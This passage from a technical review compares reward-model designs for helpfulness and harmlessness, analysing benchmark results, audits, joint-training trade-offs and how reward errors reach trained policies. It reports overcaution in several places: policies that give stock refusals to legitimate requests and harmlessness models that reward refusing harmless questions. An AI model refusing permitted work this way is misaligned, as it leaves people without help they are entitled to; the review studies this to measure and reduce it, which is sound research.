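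The single head had access to the request but still did worst. It lacked the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so its poor result is evidence that those labels help, but not that separate parameters help.

The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy. The first two columns give that policy's win rate against the original policy on the BeaverTails-V benchmark, so 50% means no change. The last column gives the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer.

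| Reward model's design | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| Single head | 13.9 | 29.1 | 37.3 |
| Sequential | 51.4 | 52.6 | 48.5 |
| Parallel | 62.7 | 67.9 | 31.7 |

The policy trained on the single head learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. The success rate of attacks against it fell by 11 points, so a developer who measured only that rate would have considered it safer. But the judge gave its uninformative refusals lower scores, even for harmlessness.

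The figures for the parallel design are identical to those of the full Pragma-VL method, which trains the policy to recognise risks in images before reinforcement learning. If the other policies skipped that stage, it would be fairer to compare them with the Pragma-VL ablation that also skips it. That ablation had win rates of 58.5% on helpfulness and 65.1% on harmlessness, and 38.8% of attacks on it succeeded. The parallel design would still lead the sequential one, but by a smaller margin.

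### When sharing a backbone helps

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for sharing parameters. Its method, SMORM, trains two kinds of head on one backbone. One learns an overall score from preference pairs, and the other learns to predict ratings of several attributes. The loss is the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss for the first and the squared error for the second, and the two kinds of head can be trained on entirely different prompts and answers.

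The researchers prove that, with enough data, joint training gives each head a lower error than training it alone. The idea is that both kinds of label carry information about the same backbone parameters, and more information reduces random error. Wen and colleagues adapt the proof to support their parallel design.

Both papers assume that the attributes tend to rise with the overall score, but the central step of the proof doesn't depend on this. It squares the inner product between the two heads' gradients, so attributes that move in exactly the opposite direction would help just as much. Khan reached a similar conclusion about opposed labels with separate heads. The more important assumption is that the network has enough capacity for one setting of the backbone to be right for every head. This assumption excludes interference from limited capacity, so the theorem can't be used as evidence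 that such interference doesn't happen.

A small example shows what changes without it. Suppose that one shared parameter should ideally be 0 for helpfulness and d for safety, and that each objective has n noisy measurements of its ideal value, with variance 1. Trained alone, safety has an expected squared error of 1/n. Joint training averages the two estimates, which halves the variance but moves the result d/2 away from the right value for safety:

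$$\text{error alone}=\frac1n,\qquad \text{error together}=\frac{1}{2n}+\frac{d^2}{4}.$$

Sharing parameters reduces the safety error when the number of safety measurements, n, is below 2/d², where d is the difference between the objectives. For d = 0.1, the threshold is 200 measurements. Sharing lowers the error from 0.020 to 0.0125 at n = 50 but raises it from 0.001 to 0.003 at n = 1,000. A developer with little safety data may therefore gain from sharing even when the objectives differ somewhat, but may lose from it as the data grow.

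SMORM's attributes come from HelpSteer2, which rates qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and from UltraFeedback, which rates instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Neither dataset rates safety, and most of these qualities are positively correlated. However, RewardBench has a safety category, so the results show how accuracy on safety changes when a reward model also learns attributes of helpfulness. The table gives the overall head's accuracy when it is trained alone and when it is trained with the attribute head.

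| Backbone | Preference pairs | Safety | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 | 66.2 → 81.1 | 64.2 → 71.0 |
| Gemma, 2B | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 | 73.8 → 78.8 | 68.2 → 72.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 | 64.9 → 80.5 | 68.5 → 77.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 | 86.7 → 85.9 | 76.3 → 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Skywork, 80,000 | 79.8 → 80.7 | 65.8 → 69.6 |
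| Llama 3.2, 3B | UltraFeedback | 45.2 → 44.3 | 52.9 → 56.4 |

The average rose in all six comparisons, while safety rose in four and fell by less than a point in two. With ten times as many preference pairs, the safety gain shrank from about 15 points to 5 for Gemma and disappeared for Mistral, as expected from the example. The attribute data also changed between those runs, so the number of pairs may not be the only reason.

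Differences in training could account for part of the 15-point gains, because Zhang and colleagues copied the single-head figures for Gemma and Mistral from an earlier paper. In the two Llama comparisons, safety scores changed by only 0.9 points in either direction.

Sharing helped the attribute head much more. When the researchers averaged its ratings into one score, joint training improved safety accuracy by 15 to 29 points on Gemma and Mistral. The attribute data had no safety ratings, so most of this improvement must have come from the preference pairs through the shared backbone.

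Zhang and colleagues also tested separate models. They trained one for the overall score and one for the attributes, then used their average score to pick the best of many answers from a 2-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model judged the chosen answers. The separate pair did worse than the overall model alone because the weak attribute model made the average worse, while SMORM did better than both. Separate networks prevent interference during training, but a poor score from one can still damage the combined reward.

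A second theorem in the same paper guarantees a reasonable *average* attribute score when the overall score is high, as long as the attributes' covariances with the overall score add up to at least zero. Covariances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.3 add up to 1.0, so the guarantee holds even if the last attribute is safety and falls as the overall score rises.

### Costs and remaining interference

| Design | Cost of scoring an answer | Where objectives can still interfere |
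|---|---|---|
| One backbone, one score | One pass | In the backbone and the head |
| Several heads, backbone trained jointly | One pass | In the backbone, and in the rule that combines scores |
| Several heads, frozen backbone | One pass | In the gate, and in features learned before freezing |
| One adapter per objective | One pass per adapter | In the merging network, and in any earlier shared training |
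| Separate models | One pass per model | In the rule that combines scores |

Separate models also take the most memory. Two reward models with 7 billion parameters each together need 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about twice as much as one model with two heads, because the heads add almost nothing. The cost of labels can matter more than memory, since Safe RLHF needs two rankings and two safety labels for every pair, whereas a mixed reward model can learn from separate collections of helpfulness and safety pairs.

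The controlled evidence of harm comes mainly from single-score models, such as those of Tanwar and Atanasova. A researcher could separate the effect of multiple heads from that of richer labels by using a dataset such as PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels every pair for both helpfulness and safety. They would train a helpfulness-only model, a safety-only model and a jointly trained two-head model on the same labels, then compare each head with the model trained only on its objective. Any loss of safety in the two-head model would have to come from the shared backbone, because contradictory labels would no longer train the same score.

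### What a combined score loses

Even perfect separate scores can give a policy the wrong incentive. Take four answers to the robbery request, with invented scores from 0 to 1, and combine them by an equally weighted average, by Meta's rule with and without a risk tag on the prompt, and by the product that OpenAI used for GPT-5:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Meta's rule, no tag | Meta's rule, tag | Product |
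|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Vague hints | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.40 | 0.95 | **0.68** | 0.40 | 0.95 | **0.38** |
| Curt refusal | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.10 | **0.98** | 0.10 |

Without a tag, Meta's rule scores the vague hints highest, because their safety score is just above the threshold, beyond which it no longer counts. With a tag, the rule scores the curt refusal slightly above the refusal with alternatives. The average and the product both rank the refusal with alternatives first, but the average ranks the full plan first once helpfulness has more than about 62% of the weight. Safe RLHF ranks answers by a weighted sum at any given moment, so it has the same weakness whenever λ is too low.

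The combined score also doesn't show how a response scored on each objective. An average of 0.50 could come from the full plan or from a mediocre answer that scores 0.50 on both. Developers who use multiple heads or separate models can record both scores throughout policy training without extra computation, and stop if the safety score falls while the combined reward is still rising.

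## Audits of released reward models and effects on the trained policy

Someone who downloads a released reward model usually can't retrain it with the helpfulness data left out to measure how much joint training weakened its safety performance, so they have to rely on tests of the finished model. Public benchmarks now cover more than a hundred reward models, and they are more useful for finding safety weaknesses than for explaining them.

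### A trade-off among the strongest models

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on requests from real users, covering 37 kinds of situation for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. The models included ordinary reward models and chat models prompted to compare answers. The test uses both single pairs of answers and lists in which a good answer must beat every worse one. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models.

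| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 81.4 | 63.9 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 76.4 | 70.5 | 51.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4 | 79.5 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 54.3 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B | 56.2 | 54.5 | 35.5 | 35.1 |

Zhou and colleagues ranked the top ten models on each objective and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. They conclude that it is hard for a reward model to be competitive on both.

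This is weak evidence because, with only ten models, a rank correlation must be about 0.65 or stronger in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The result also depends on the format. In the published scores, the rank correlation among the top ten is about −0.67 on lists but +0.08 on pairs. Across all 19 models, helpfulness and harmlessness scores are positively correlated, at about 0.7 on pairs and 0.8 on lists.

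Looking only at the top of a leaderboard can by itself create an apparent trade-off between objectives, because a model that is weak on one gets into the top ten only if it is strong on the other. If two scores were independent and normally distributed, keeping only the models with an above-average total would produce a correlation of about −0.47 between them. Some chat models also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety rules, which lowers their harmlessness scores independently of any parameter sharing.

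Even without these problems, comparing released models couldn't isolate negative transfer. Starling has almost five times as many parameters as Eurus and learned from rankings of several answers, while Eurus's developers trained it for difficult reasoning. Their data, labels and backbones all differ, and neither has an otherwise identical version trained only on safety data.

A positive correlation between helpfulness and safety scores doesn't rule out negative transfer either. Suppose a weak backbone would score 70% on each objective if trained on it alone, but scores 68% on helpfulness and 64% on safety after joint training. A stronger backbone would score 85% on each alone, but scores 83% and 79% after joint training. Helpfulness and safety rise together across the two jointly trained models, even though joint training lowered each model's safety score by six points.

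### What a safety score combines

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its safety section has 490 pairs in which the refusal should score higher and 250 in which the answer should. Among the top 20 open models at the time, safety scores ranged from 65.8% to 92.2%. StarChat2-15B scored 93.9% on ordinary chat but 65.8% on safety, while SOLAR-10.7B scored 81.6% on chat and 85.5% on safety.

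Because the safety score pools all 740 pairs, very different reward models can get the same result:

| Behaviour | Should refuse | Should respond | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers refusals | 100% | 0% | 66.2% |
| Prefers too many refusals | 100% | 47% | 82.1% |
| Equally accurate on both | 82% | 82% | 82.0% |
| Often prefers harmful answers | 73% | 100% | 82.1% |

StarChat2 therefore scored slightly below a program that always prefers refusals without reading the request.

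Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder. A model must pick one correct answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. These are some of the results in the paper's leaderboard, in percent:

| Reward model | Average | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
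| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 96.9 | 81.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 93.1 | 67.7 |

All 21 models on this leaderboard scored at least 88% on safety, compared with 33% for the small mixed models of Tanwar and Atanasova, so a general-purpose reward model can evidently do very well on this test. The newer version of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 2.7 points higher on safety than the older one but half a point lower overall. A developer choosing by the average would therefore have kept the version with the lower safety score.

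However, the safety set does not appear to test for over-refusal. Malik and colleagues build each item from one non-compliant answer and three compliant ones. If the non-compliant answer is always the correct one, as this implies, a model could score 100% by always preferring non-compliance. The older benchmark at least included over-refusal in its total.

The "Ties" column comes from questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Skywork's 3-billion-parameter model usually ranked safety answers correctly, scoring 93.1%, but it scored only 67.7% on Ties, where its score gaps were often badly proportioned.

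### Whether ArmoRM's safety head measures safety

ArmoRM's 19 labelled heads should make auditing easier, because a developer can read the safety score directly. A 2026 audit tested whether the heads measure what their names suggest. A head passed if it ranked at least 65% of pairs correctly and its score differences were statistically significant and large enough to matter.

On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only the readability head passed. The safety head was 52.0% accurate and the helpfulness head 42.9%. On RewardBench, 17 heads passed and the safety head was 85.1% accurate. On HelpSteer2, 18 passed. According to the audit, the heads work, but HH-RLHF mixes too many qualities to show it.

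This explanation is plausible, but the sample may also matter. The audit used the first 800 pairs of the pooled dataset instead of a random sample. If most came from red-teaming conversations, a good helpfulness head should score below 50%, because the preferred answer would often be the less helpful one. The safety head's 52% would then be the more worrying result.

Even on RewardBench, the safety head's accuracy ranged from 95% on offensive requests to 60% on Do Not Answer, with 87% on dangerous requests and 86% on XSTest's harmful requests. The small mixed models in the controlled experiments also did worst on Do Not Answer, so this set may be hard for reasons largely unrelated to how a particular model was built.

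The audit also included 200 pairs built from HelpSteer2 in which one answer was clearly more helpful and the other rated qualities were about equal. The safety head scored the more helpful answer higher in 71% of pairs, and the helpfulness head did so in 67%. The difference between the heads is within sampling error, but the result shows that the safety head responds to helpfulness too. A rising safety score during policy training could therefore mean only that the answers are getting better written.

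The heads' weight vectors are almost perpendicular, yet the safety and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.71 on HH-RLHF answers. These facts are compatible, because the covariance of two heads' scores is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_1^\top f,\,w_2^\top f)=w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2,$$

where f is the backbone's features and Σ their covariance matrix. Take the perpendicular weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two independent features with variances 9 and 1. The scores have covariance 9 − 1 = 8 and variance 10 each, so their correlation is 0.8. Making heads perpendicular doesn't make them independent if one strong feature feeds them both.

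### Safety features inside a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features below the level of heads. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-oriented pairs, then trained a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Theirs had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

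To find features related to safety, Shi and colleagues added up each feature's activation over all preferred answers, h⁺, and over all rejected ones, h⁻, and calculated

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}.$$

The constant C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest scores, and 32 went into the final set. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

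The interpretations need some care. GPT-4o described the top feature as content that promotes harm, but the feature's score of +0.59 means it is more active in the preferred, safer answers. The feature may respond to harmful *topics*, which a good refusal often names.

Shi and colleagues used the features to find the small share of training pairs with the strongest safety signal, flipped their labels, and trained new reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety section fell substantially, while accuracy on chat barely changed. Stable chat scores are therefore no evidence that safety is intact. However, wrong labels caused the drop, so this isn't an example of negative transfer.

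The uncorrupted models also show that a reward model trained on safety-oriented data need not learn a blanket preference for refusals. The smaller one scored 92.3% on RewardBench's safety section and 89% on chat. Even if it got all 490 harmful requests in the safety section right, it must have ranked at least 77% of the harmless ones correctly to reach that score. Researchers could therefore build a much better baseline than the harmlessness-only models in earlier experiments.

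### How often separate reward models disagree

Disagreement between two separately trained reward models shows how much the objectives themselves conflict, at least as those models learned them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured this with helpfulness and harmlessness models based on GPT-2 large, each trained on its own part of HH-RLHF. The models scored answers from a policy not optimised for either objective.

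| Prompts | Objectives | Pairs ordered the same way |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% |

The two models agree on 26% of pairs, while unrelated scores would agree on 50%. Any single score must contradict one of the models on the other 74%, so its average agreement with them can't exceed 26 + 74/2 = 63%. A mixed reward model would therefore look mediocre by this measure even if joint training did no damage.

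Part of the disagreement arises because the harmlessness model wrongly rewards refusals of harmless questions. This can't explain all of it, because agreement was equally low on BeaverTails, where Lee and colleagues consider the prompts harmful and refusal correct. The measure may also combine answers to different prompts. If so, some of the disagreement comes from differences between the prompts, since Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt.

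### Whether the errors reach the policy

Lee and colleagues also saw the harmlessness model's flaw in policies trained with it. When the prompt set a high weight on harmlessness, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised them, so testing the policy with its own reward model would have hidden the problem.

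Other errors have much smaller effects. In the *Hummer* study, Wu and colleagues took reward models trained on several qualities, trained them further on one, and measured how often the resulting policies gave answers that received GPT-4's highest harmfulness rating. They also fine-tuned every policy on a general instruction dataset, after which the rate was already about 12%. The extra reward-model training raised it by an average of 1.7 percentage points for Anthropic's data, 1.4 for UltraFeedback and 0.4 for Hummer.

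Changes in the policies didn't closely match changes in the reward models. Further training on instruction following made the UltraFeedback reward model prefer harmful answers on jailbreak prompts 8.5 points more often, and the policy's harmfulness rose by 1.5 points. Further training on another quality lowered the reward model's rate by 0.3 points, but the policy's harmfulness still rose by 1.6 points. Differences this small could be noise, and they come from specialisation after joint training, not from joint training itself.

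Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why reward-model errors can have such different effects. In their simplest model of policy training, each answer y has a logit z(y), which determines its probability π(y), and the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d z(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average score. Suppose that the average is 0.6 and that the policy answers the robbery request with the full plan 20% of the time. If the plan scores 0.7, its logit rises at a rate of 0.02. If it scores 0.5, its logit falls at the same rate, even if the reward model wrongly ranks the plan above a curt refusal that scores 0.4. The second error is mostly harmless because training moves away from both answers.

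Some reward model errors can help the trained policy. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, training with the true rewards made the policy settle on it for a long time. Lowering its reward to −1 led the policy directly to the best answer. Similarly, a reward model that underrates curt refusals might help a policy learn to refuse and offer safe alternatives, provided that the policy already gives such answers sometimes and harmful answers score low.

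Errors on very unlikely answers also matter little at first, but this guarantee weakens rapidly as training goes on. The bound that Shang and colleagues prove requires the initial probability of the misjudged answers to be below a limit. If the answers' feature vectors have length one, that limit shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, for each unit of training time. A rare harmful answer with a high score can therefore still become common under long optimisation.

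Ranking accuracy treats all these errors alike, and it is a poor predictor of policy training results. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and measured their improvement using ArmoRM's combined score as a proxy for the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They didn't test safety separately. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports a negative correlation between top reward models' RewardBench scores and the performance of policies trained with them.

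Policies can also keep safety behaviour when later training pulls the other way. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* trained four tool-using policies with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety first and helpfulness second. It measured how much of the safety gain survived:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}.$$

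In the agent study, an average of 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training. By contrast, ordinary helpfulness training reduced the share of harmless answers from Xu and colleagues' chat policy from 90% to 57%. Being safe in the agent study mostly meant checking before acting on a legitimate request, which conflicts with helpfulness less directly than refusing does. When the agents were trained for helpfulness first, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training.

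Across the study's training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, even though the training examples' safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01). The examples therefore don't obviously explain the trade-off. The study used DPO with adapters and no reward model, so the trade-off arose in the policies' own training. A developer who sees a policy become less safe therefore can't assume that the reward model is the cause.

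### A test for hidden loss of safety

A test for hidden loss should compare matched reward models first and then check whether any difference reaches a policy:

1. Train safety-only, helpfulness-only and mixed reward models from the same backbone, with at least three random seeds each. Use identical safety pairs in the safety-only and mixed models, and include harmless requests that sound dangerous.
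2. Report accuracy on should-refuse and should-respond pairs separately, and break each down by type of request.
3. Count the pairs that only the safety-only model gets right, b, and those that only the mixed model gets right, c.
4. Compare the score gaps between good and bad answers as well as their order.
5. Sample many answers from the policy that the reward model will train, and check which ones score highest.
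6. Train policies with the safety-only and mixed reward models, and measure harmful answers and over-refusals with a judge that played no part in training.

The counts in step 3 show changes that average accuracy can hide. If b = c = 50 on 1,000 pairs, both models have the same accuracy, but joint training has made 50 correct judgments wrong and corrected 50 others. If b = 70 and c = 30, accuracy has fallen by four points. The standard error of the change is roughly √(b + c)/1,000, or one point, so this loss would be hard to attribute to chance.

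Score gaps can reveal a decline before any ranking changes. Suppose a refusal beats the robbery plan by 3.0 in the safety-only model and by 0.2 in the mixed one. Both models rank the pair correctly, but the predicted probability that the refusal wins falls from 95% to 55%. Researchers should also compare gaps on unrelated pairs, such as article summaries, because a mixed model may be less confident about everything. They can also adapt the Ties score to check whether the lowest-scoring acceptable refusal beats the highest-scoring harmful answer by more than the spread in scores among acceptable refusals.

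Sampling matters because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers. If a reward model ranks a refusal above any one harmful answer 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the refusal outscores every answer in a set of three harmful answers 86% of the time, but in a set of 15 only 46% of the time. Harmful answers that score above the policy's average for a prompt matter most, because training tends to make them more likely.

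Together, the results can help a developer decide what to do next:

| Mixed model compared with safety-only model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Worse on should-refuse, better on should-respond | It has lost some blanket preference for refusals |
| Worse on both | Joint training has damaged safety judgment |
| Same accuracy, smaller gaps on safety pairs only | The safety signal has weakened |
| Worse on one type of request only | Data for that type may be scarce or contradictory |
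| No difference, but its policy is less safe | Look at score combination and policy training |

The first pattern can still be dangerous if the mixed model now scores harmful answers above safe ones on many requests. Repeating the comparison with a higher safety weight would show whether reweighting is enough to fix this problem.
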